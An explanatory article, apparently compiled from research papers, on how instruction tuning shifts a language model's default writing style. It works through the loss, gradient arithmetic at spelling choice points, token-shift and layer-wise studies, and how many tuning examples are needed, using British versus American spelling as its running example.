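# Instruction tuning as a way to change the default writing style of language models

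## What are instruction tuning, default style and style norms?

Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests paired with example answers. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that responds to people. The example answers also shape the model's spelling, layout, length, tone and the phrases it uses often. A model's default style is how it writes when neither the user nor the developer mentions style. A style norm is a stated rule or preference about form, such as "use British spelling".

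Suppose a user types "Explain to a child why the sky changes at sunset" into three models. The answers below are invented.

- A base model, which has had no training beyond its first pass over large amounts of text: "Explain to a child why the moon changes shape. Explain to a child why the sea is salty."
- An instruction-tuned model in its default style: "Great question! At sunset, sunlight crosses more air before it reaches you. The air scatters the blue light away, so the colors left over are red and orange, and gray clouds can look pink."
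- The same model after further tuning towards British spelling: "Great question! At sunset, sunlight crosses more air before it reaches you. The air scatters the blue light away, so the colours left over are red and orange, and grey clouds can look pink."

Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, described behaviour like the base model's in the company's GPT-3 model. He told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that if asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce more requests of that kind, about climate change or the big bang. The two tuned answers differ in only two words, "colors" and "gray". Each is a choice point, a place where both the form that follows the norm and a competing form are possible.

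### How a base model becomes a tuned one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this product is high for a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Such a collection often contains lists of similar requests, such as exercise sheets, so a second request is a reasonable prediction after the first. Pretraining also gives the model a probability for "colours" rather than "colors" in any given context. This probability, called the pretraining prior, depends on how often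 each spelling appeared in similar contexts during pretraining.

Instruction tuning keeps the procedure and changes the text. Each training example joins a request to an answer, with markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin and another that ends the answer. In the recipe of Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the quantity that training reduces, the loss, counts only the tokens of the answer:

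L = −Σ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens tⱼ of the answer

Lowering L raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the request and the preceding part of the answer. Training on an answer that contains "colours" therefore makes "colours" more probable at that point. The word "color" in the request is part of the context but does not count towards the loss. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) tested a variant that also counts the request tokens. Some authors use "instruction tuning" to include reinforcement learning as well, but the term now usually means supervised training on request-answer pairs, the only kind Wang and colleagues used in their experiments.

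Of the twelve instruction-tuning datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, some are older language-processing exercises recast as instructions, some were written by people, and some were generated by other models. The datasets differ greatly in style, whether or not anyone chose those styles. For example, answers in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by chatbot users, are on average more than eleven times as long as those in Flan V2, a collection of recast exercises.

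Preference training usually follows instruction tuning. People compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, which Shi also describes, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of compared answers. Because people judge whole answers, preference training can make a stylistic habit more common even if no one stated a rule about it. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference training.

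A developer can also influence style through prompting, without training the model or changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains the model by learning a small addition to its weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at a rank of 8. On the largest GPT-3 model, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full retraining and a third of the graphics memory. Because W stays fixed, the developer can remove the addition later.

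The name "instruction tuning" goes back to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). They tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions, then tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task left out of its training. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. The aim was to get correct answers to standard exercises, with little attention to writing style.

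The manner of the answers mattered more in InstructGPT, which OpenAI researchers described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with written answers, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also judged, among other things, whether the language suited a customer assistant. They clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had tuned on the FLAN data.

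### Ability, obedience and default

A model's ability to write in a style, its obedience when asked to use that style, and its default style are separate properties. For example, a model may be able to write British English but not do so on request, or it may do so on request but revert to "colors" when nobody asks.

Ability is the weakest of them. "Colour" appears many times in a base model's pretraining text, so the model can continue a British newspaper article in British spelling. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training of InstructGPT as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. That account is very plausible for spelling. It is less so for norms whose forms barely occur in the pretraining text, such as some notations in gender-inclusive Polish, where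 the model may have to learn the form as well as the habit of using it.

Obedience means using a style on request, and it can be partial. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on encyclopedic questions. The paper's classifier marked 79% of the answers as American under a neutral prompt and 45% when the prompt asked for British English. The classifier uses vocabulary and phrasing as well as spelling, so the 45% is not a rate of spelling mistakes. It was right about 93% of the time on news passages.

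OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a March commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines defaults as the model's "best guess" when the user and developer have stated no preference. It counts tone and style among these defaults, which even implicit cues may change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the document around five values. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the new version drops most of the style rules. The models still have a default style, since a model has to spell "colour" one way or the other even if its developer has no preference.

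An experiment measures a model's default style only if the style norm appears in neither the request nor the system prompt. If the test prompt includes "use British spelling", the result measures how well the model follows that instruction.

### From a written norm to a training set

The rule "use British spelling" is not precise enough for annotators to write consistent training examples. British publishers disagree over "organise" and "organize". Names such as the World Trade Center keep their American spelling, and so do quotations from American sources. In computer code, "color" may be the only form that works. British writers use "programme" for television but "program" for computers. Annotators need written guidance that settles these cases with examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI guided its contractors with written instructions, direct feedback on particular examples and informal conversation.

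The annotators then rewrite answers. In the sunset example, they would keep the request and change only "colors" to "colours" and "gray" to "grey" in the answer. If they also cut "Great question!", the pair would reflect a second norm that nobody had written down. Annotators can make many of the changes from a word list, such as the 1,813 matched American and British forms that Nayeem and Rafiei compiled, which cover both spelling and vocabulary. But British writers spell the noun "practice" and the verb "practise", so a person or a careful program has to check how the sentence uses the word.

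*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) documents the whole process for a harder norm, Polish that does not use masculine forms for everyone. Two annotators rewrote legal acts, news, narratives and other texts, and a third reviewed the results. Several rewordings of one sentence may be equally valid, so the usual measures of agreement between annotators did not fit. The study instead measured agreement on where to make changes, which was about 94% for texts and 87 to 90% for tokens. Even with guidance, trained annotators had to use their judgement at some choice points. Agreement should be higher for spelling, because most of its choice points are visible in the word itself.

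The last step is to test the model on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Wróblewska and Żuk trained on 23,532 proofreading examples, monitored progress on another 2,732 and tested on a further 5,278. The strictness of the test depends on what the developer holds out. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from users who had contributed nothing to the training data, while Wei and colleagues withheld entire types of task. A developer who trained a model to use British spelling in science explanations would learn more from testing it on recipes and business letters than on more science explanations. The test requests should also be free of regional forms, because a user who writes "color" may prompt the model to do the same. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore removed every question that contained a word from their list.

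The score is a compliance rate, which is either the share of choice points at which the model follows the norm or the share of answers that follow it throughout. The two can differ a lot. If a model chooses the British form 95% of the time, independently at each choice point, about 81% of answers with four choice points will be free of American spellings (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), but only about 36% of answers with twenty. Neither rate should include answers with no choice points, because they would pass under any norm.

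A finished training set does not guarantee that the model will follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledged in a March 2026 commentary that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the written specification, and that a model may generalise from its examples in unintended ways. The model is tested against the written norm, but its habits depend on the examples and on what it learned before being trained on them.

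### Two sources of conflict

New examples may have to counteract the pretraining prior, where the competing form was more common in the text the base model learned from. They may also have to counteract earlier post-training, in which example answers or preference judgements strengthened a habit that the base model had only weakly or not at all. In the sunset example, "colors" could easily come from pretraining, given how much American English there is on the web. A tuned model that opens most of its answers with "Great question!" more likely learned to do so in post-training, since the phrase is addressed to a person who has just asked something.

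A researcher can try to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Nayeem and Rafiei did this for five model families, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a British or an American form. All five base models gave the British version a lower probability, and the gap was wider after post-training in every family. American forms were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets they examined. Both stages may therefore contribute to the default towards American English, but Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that post-training caused the wider gap, since showing that would take a controlled experiment. The comparison needs more care for a phrase such as "Great question!", because a base model may not answer at all unless the prompt includes a few examples of the format.

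The source of a habit affects what a developer can do about it. To remove a habit that comes from post-training, a developer can, at least in principle, go back to the base model and tune it again on different answers. A habit that comes from pretraining is already in the base model, so unless the developer pretrains again on other text, the new tuning examples have to outweigh it. Other examples in the tuning data may also counteract the new ones. For instance, a developer who adds British answers to a standard collection and leaves the rest unchanged trains the model on both "colours" and "colors".

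Wróblewska and Żuk started from models that other developers had already instruction-tuned. The models' resistance to the new examples may therefore reflect both the Polish in the pretraining text and habits from the earlier tuning, and the experiments did not measure how much each contributed.

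## How does training on examples change what a model writes by default?

Instruction tuning changes a model's default style by making the forms used in the example answers more probable. The size of the increase depends on how probable a form was before training, how consistently the examples use it, and how long the training runs. For a choice between two spellings, the increase is simple enough to calculate.

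### Which tokens count towards the loss

The usual loss, cross-entropy, counts only the tokens of the answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, average it over all the answer tokens in a dataset, so every token has the same weight, whether it is a comma or the word "colours". If a 200-token answer has four points where the spelling could vary, only 2% of the loss terms bear directly on the spelling norm, and the rest train everything else about the answer, including habits that nobody chose.

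Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested the variant that also includes the request's tokens in the loss, except for the markers that separate the turns. The model therefore also learns to predict what users write. If many users in the data write "color", each instance raises the probability of "color" in a user's turn. Some of that may carry over to the model's turn, because the same weights produce both. Shi and colleagues did not test the effect on spelling, so its size is unclear.

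The experiments measured general quality. Including the requests in the training loss helped most when the requests were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. With one set of 13,533 examples, a judge model rated the tuned model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 9.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% under the usual loss. With LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,030 examples, the rate hardly changed.

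Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. After training on LIMA, the model trained on the requests as well as the answers had a higher loss on the training answers than the model trained on the answers alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). It also reproduced the training answers less closely. This is an advantage for general ability but could be a drawback for teaching a style norm, since the developer wants the model to adopt the form of the examples.

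Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, giving request and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 in the training loss. They averaged the results over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction following. The usual setting, 0 for requests and 1 for answers, was not the best for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Full weight on both was best for one. The best setting beat the usual one by 6.55% on average, but that figure is probably too high because they picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model follows a style norm by default.

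They also found that answer-only training made the requests less probable, even though the loss includes no request tokens. The average probability of the answers hardly changed, except in the Mistral model family. However, an average over all the tokens in an answer can stay nearly the same when the probabilities of a few tokens change a lot, and a style norm usually concerns only a few tokens.

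### The push from one example

At a choice point with two possible forms, let p be the probability of the norm-following form and 1 − p that of the competing form. The log-odds are z = log(p / (1 − p)), with natural logarithms. They are zero when the two forms are equally probable and positive when the norm-following form is ahead. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which has the slope dp/dz = p(1 − p). If the example answer contains the norm-following form, the loss at that point is L = −log p, and so

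dL/dz = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1

The gradient is negative, so raising the log-odds lowers the loss. Its size, 1 − p, is the probability that the model still gives to the competing form, "colors". The size therefore shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write "colours", from 0.76 when p is 24% to 0.05 when p is 95%. If the example contains "colors" instead, the gradient is p, and training lowers the log-odds.

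In practice, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient on the logits is again p − 1 for the token in the example and the token's own probability for every other token. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model gave the example's token a low probability, such as at the openings of answers. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) reports that opening words such as "Certainly" had a markedly high average loss during tuning, which corresponds to a low p.

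An example also changes the model's predictions for other requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. For a small training step on request x with answer y, the change in the log-probabilities for another request x′ is approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient on the logits. K measures how much a weight change that affects the logits for x also affects those for x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Training on a sunset description that contains "colours" will therefore change the spelling in a business letter only to the extent that K connects the two contexts. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer. Each later token also depends on the tokens before it, which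 complicates the calculation.

### How far the probability has to move

Suppose one model writes the norm-following form 24% of the time before tuning and another writes it 1% of the time (these figures are invented). The table shows the increase in log-odds each model needs.

| Starting probability | Push from the first example | Increase to reach 50% | Increase to reach 95% | Increase to reach 99% |
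|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.76 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |

The rare form has almost twice as far to go to reach 95%, but it doesn't necessarily need twice as many examples, because each example's push stays close to its maximum for most of the way. If each example raises z by 0.1 × (1 − p), the model that starts at 24% needs about 230 choice points to reach 95%, and the one that starts at 1% needs about 265. Going from 95% to 99% takes more than 800 more, because each example now adds very little.

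The calculation behind these counts is too simple to forecast real training. It assumes that training adjusts the log-odds directly, whereas a real training step changes weights that also affect thousands of other predictions. Common training algorithms also rescale the gradient, so the steps do not shrink exactly as calculated. Finally, the calculation assumes that each form is a single token, but a rare notation may take several, each with its own low probability.

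How often a model follows the norm at a given probability p depends on how it picks its tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, it follows the norm every time once p passes 50%. If it samples according to the probabilities, a p of 95% still leaves one violation in twenty choices on average. With ten independent choice points per answer, 95% per choice gives about 60% fully compliant answers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and 99% gives about 90% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The extra training needed to get from 95% to 99% therefore matters a good deal to a reader who notices a single "color".

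Inconsistent examples set a limit of their own. If a share q of the choice points in the training data follow the norm, the average gradient is

q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q

This is zero when p = q. If the examples follow the norm at only 90% of choice points, the loss is lowest when the model also follows it 90% of the time, and training pushes p down on average once it rises above 90%. At that rate, about 35% of answers with ten independent choice points would follow the norm at all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

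That result assumes that the violations are scattered at random, so the context doesn't help to predict them. Suppose instead that nine out of ten example answers use British spelling throughout and the tenth uses American spelling throughout. The loss is then lowest for a model that keeps to whichever spelling it uses first in an answer, and about 90% of its answers comply in full. If this model, or the one trained on scattered violations, always outputs its most probable token, every answer complies. So a 90% consistent training set could produce anything from 35% to 100% fully compliant answers, even when training works perfectly.

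### Which tokens change in real models

An early and influential study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), compared base and tuned models to find where they differ. It used three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two of the tuned models, Vicuna (based on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct (based on Mistral), had only instruction tuning. The third, Llama-2-Chat (based on Llama-2), also had reinforcement learning.

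The tuned model answered a request, always using its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranked the base model's candidates for the next token. They called a position unshifted if the tuned model's token ranked first among those candidates, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

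Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens in the Llama-2-Chat answers were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5–7% across the three pairs, although the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama-2-Chat. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here" and the "Great" of "Great question", along with words used in refusals. The word "Chihuahua" was unshifted in an answer about the smallest breed of dog. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining, and then designed a prompting method for untuned models.

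These categories are too coarse for a norm such as British spelling. If "colors" is the base model's first choice and "colours" its second, a tuned model that always writes "colours" has reversed the default, yet the position counts as marginal. The marginal category held 14.5% of the Llama-2-Chat tokens. Some of those may be such reversals, but the published totals do not separate them from ordinary differences in wording.

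A small share of shifted tokens does not prove that training changed only style. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict from the words before them, so two related models will agree on most positions however their training differed. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics and found that 5.5% of tokens shifted after supervised tuning, compared with 0.2% after a form of reinforcement learning. Many of the words that shifted after supervised tuning, such as "requested" and "allowed", reflected the phrasing of the training data.

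### How early words steer later ones

Lin and colleagues also found that the differences shrink as an answer goes on. After about the first five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end of an answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1. But the base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words. After "Thank you for asking! The", it is likely to continue the polite answer already begun. The method therefore shows whether the base model would write the next token in that position, but not whether it would ever have reached that position by itself.

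For example, suppose a base model writes "colours" 24% of the time, follows "colours" with "grey" 90% of the time, and follows "colors" with "grey" 5% of the time. On its own, it will write "grey" in about 25% of answers (0.24 × 0.90 + 0.76 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25). But if the base model is given a tuned model's text that already contains "colours", its first choice is "grey", so that word counts as unshifted. Tuning has changed the usual spelling of both words, but Lin's method detects only the first change.

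In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) used a measure called the branching factor to estimate how many continuations a model treats as plausible at each step. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 12 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models overall. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, where tuning could lower the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

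In one experiment, a large base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the answers, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these interventions came early, and together they sharply reduced the base model's branching factor. This supports the view that a few opening words can lead a base model into a kind of writing it could already produce. However, the experiment measured how narrow the choice of words became and did not score the style of the results.

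Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in base models as well as tuned ones, even when the prompt consists of random characters. Part of the growing agreement that Lin and colleagues observed may therefore have little to do with tuning, because there are fewer plausible ways to continue late in an answer.

A few tokens can also have a disproportionate effect. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. When they inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, the base model gradually recovered the trained model's accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions undid the gain. Supervised tuning changed many more token positions than reinforcement learning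 did, a pattern that *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports. Both papers concern mathematics, so they support the general point about early and critical tokens but do not measure style.

Either instruction tuning or preference training can narrow a model's choices more, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues compared the two stages on story writing using the OLMo-2 models, whose developers published the intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model, such as Llama-2-Chat, therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the example answers.

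### Where in the network the change takes place

A language model computes its next-token probabilities in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds its output to a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the logits. Several recent papers compare base and tuned models layer by layer. Most test mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, and only one of the experiments described here scored the style of the answers.

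Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base Mistral and OLMo 2 models with versions that had gone through supervised tuning but no preference training. The hidden states of the base and tuned models were very similar until the last layers. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. The weights also changed most near the end. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the final layer changed about twice as much as the early layers.

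The layers that change most were not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA to only one or more fifths of the layers and tested the models on school mathematics problems. Training only the upper-middle fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5% correct answers, against 28% for all layers. The 37.5% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of several configurations. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. Zhao and colleagues did not test a spelling norm, which could behave differently because preferring "colour" to "color" takes no mathematical reasoning.

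*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compares six pairs of models and shows that next-token predictions settle in later layers in tuned models than in base models. Zhou then took a tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and replaced the feed-forward parts of its late layers, which process each position separately, with those of the base model. The score for an assistant-like register fell from 4.73 to 3.93. Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 48.3% on a general-knowledge test but rose from 85% to 92.5% on reasoning problems, so the model's abilities did not collapse overall. The same replacement in the early layers left the register score almost unchanged, at 4.75. At least in this model, the late layers seem to account for much of the assistant's manner. Zhou chose Gemma because its late layers had the largest effect on where predictions settle, so the effect may be smaller in other models.

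A tuned model's late layers depend on changes in its earlier layers for most of their effect, so a developer can't assume that swapping in late layers alone will change a style. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) located the first token on which a base model and its tuned version disagree, then combined the early layers of one with the late layers of the other. Zhou measured the preference for the tuned model's token over the base model's as a difference in logits, which for two competing tokens is the same scale as the log-odds above. On average over five pairs, the tuned late layers raised this preference by 0.76 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when they followed the tuned model's own.

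Two models that write identical answers may have learned to do so differently. Zhou trained models with LoRA to answer in one of four formats (plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text). One group received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and another received meaningless codes that stood for the same formats. Both groups produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but the late layers relied more on the tuned early layers in the group given codes, by 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in the other. Every prompt contained a cue for the format, so the experiment did not test a new default, which a model follows without a cue.

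Where researchers find the change also depends on what they look at. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined how models handle prompts that contradict what they learned in pretraining. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and those that deal with such conflicts were mostly in the upper half of the network both before and after tuning. Tuning changed their strength but left them roughly where they were. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who had located the changes from instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers.

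### How much tuning contributes to one answer

The studies so far average over many requests. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a measure for a single prompt, which requires both the base model and its tuned version. At each layer of the tuned model, they take the current hidden state and pass it through the corresponding layer of the base model. The result is the pretraining component. The difference between the tuned layer's output and this result is the fine-tuning component. They add up each component over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compare the sizes of the two sums:

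TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖)

FTC is the fine-tuning component, PTC is the pretraining component, and the double bars stand for the size of a vector. If the pretraining sum has size 8 and the fine-tuning sum has size 2, TuCo is 0.2.

Nuti and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning component affects behaviour by multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model was running. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a 25% increase raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. The component therefore affects which opinions a model expresses, as well as how it expresses them. TuCo was higher for a randomly chosen chat than for a randomly chosen piece of ordinary web text at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, and 63% of the time in the ninth, a version of Gemma.

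TuCo measures the size of a change but not its content. A model may need only a small adjustment to write "colours" and a large one to refuse a dangerous request. The internal change can also grow while the output stays the same. When Nuti and colleagues added more and more examples of refusals to a prompt, TuCo kept rising after the model had begun to refuse. To apply the method to style, a researcher could scale the fine-tuning component up and down and count how often the model follows the norm at each setting. Nuti and colleagues ran this kind of test on opinions and general knowledge, but not on spelling, tone or layout.

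They also translated harmful requests into several languages and found that, in the larger Llama 2 model, TuCo was highest for English, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, Swahili and Malayalam. This order roughly matches how common each language is on the web. If ordinary requests show the same pattern, a default style trained mostly on English examples will affect the model's answers less in Hungarian or Swahili than in English.

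## How many examples are needed, and what makes them work?

About a hundred consistent examples can teach a model a fixed answer format, and about a thousand can give a base model the general manner of an assistant. These figures come from experiments on layout and conversation. A norm like British spelling may need more examples because it affects many different words. The content of the examples also matters, often more than their number.

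### The LIMA experiment

In 2023, developers commonly tuned models on tens of thousands of examples or more. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) used only 1,000 to tune a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters, and did no preference training. They suspected that tuning mainly teaches a model which style to use when expressing knowledge it already has, in which case a small set should be enough.

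"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" pairs varied requests with answers in a uniform style. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 come from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from a collection of language-processing tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. To make the Stack Exchange answers sound like one assistant, they dropped any that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. In wikiHow texts, they replaced the opening "This article" with "The following answer". Many of their own answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that improved results in early trials.

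The final model was trained on between five and ten passes through the examples. Zhou and colleagues chose when to stop by reading the model's answers to 50 held-out requests, because the loss on held-out text was a poor guide to quality. It rose during training even as ChatGPT's grades for the answers improved. A developer teaching a style norm has the same reason to count how many answers follow it instead of relying on the loss.

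Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of leading models of the time. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through preference training. These figures include ties, so LIMA won less often than they suggest. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

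Zhou and colleagues looked for the reasons with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6:

- **Diversity.** Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave better answers than training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose requests are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher than unfiltered ones. The filters removed both poor answers and answers in the wrong style, so the test cannot separate the two effects.
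- **Quantity.** Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

Even smaller additions had visible effects. The 1,000 examples were all single-turn, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. An appendix reports that LIMA also often failed to follow requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six examples with structural requirements greatly improved its answers, and it could then write a marketing plan under the requested headings, though its training had included no marketing plans. The evidence for the six examples is thin, since the researchers tried only a few requests and reported no success rate.

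### Format levels off early

LIMA's evaluations measured whether people liked the answers, which mixes style with substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) separated the two in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size, starting at 100 examples. Each training answer to a school mathematics problem contained a series of sub-questions with their answers, a fixed separator and then the final result. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer from the tuned models for format and reasoning errors.

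Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, the values were a = 19.47 and b = 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by about 1.35. The formula predicts 48% accuracy at 1,000 examples, close to the measured 46.5%. It can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

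The figure of 100 examples is only a rough guide. It was the smallest set the researchers tried, so fewer might have been enough. They also tested the format on the same kind of problem they had used for training, and counted format errors only among wrong answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned the Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answer was better, it chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's only 0.24% of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model. A judge's overall preference is therefore a poor measure of ability. It is also a poor measure of any single style norm, because other features of the answer may affect the judge's choice.

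### Results on newer models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest later check in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, training 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters. For three of the base models, they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 from the same datasets, and the larger sets gave no consistent gain in accuracy. This supports LIMA's claim that a small number of examples is enough, but the study did not support its emphasis on careful selection, because 1,000 LIMA examples worked no better than 1,000 drawn at random from Alpaca or UltraChat, two collections of model-generated answers. However, most of the 12 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, so a difference in style could have gone unnoticed.

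Two papers from autumn 2026 show the same split between form and content. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, researchers tuned Qwen3-8B to reason about coloured grids and then write a short program. After 250 examples, every sampled answer had a correctly marked reasoning section, but the reasoning sometimes misread the grid or named an operation that the program did not use. The format may not have been new to the model, since Qwen's reasoning models already use such markers. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, a score for learning from documents rose from 13.7 without tuning to 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with 9,625, and was still rising.

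A likely explanation is that a format recurs in every example, while the content differs. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the model learns the shared format from a few examples, and this accounts for most of the early gains, before any new capability develops.

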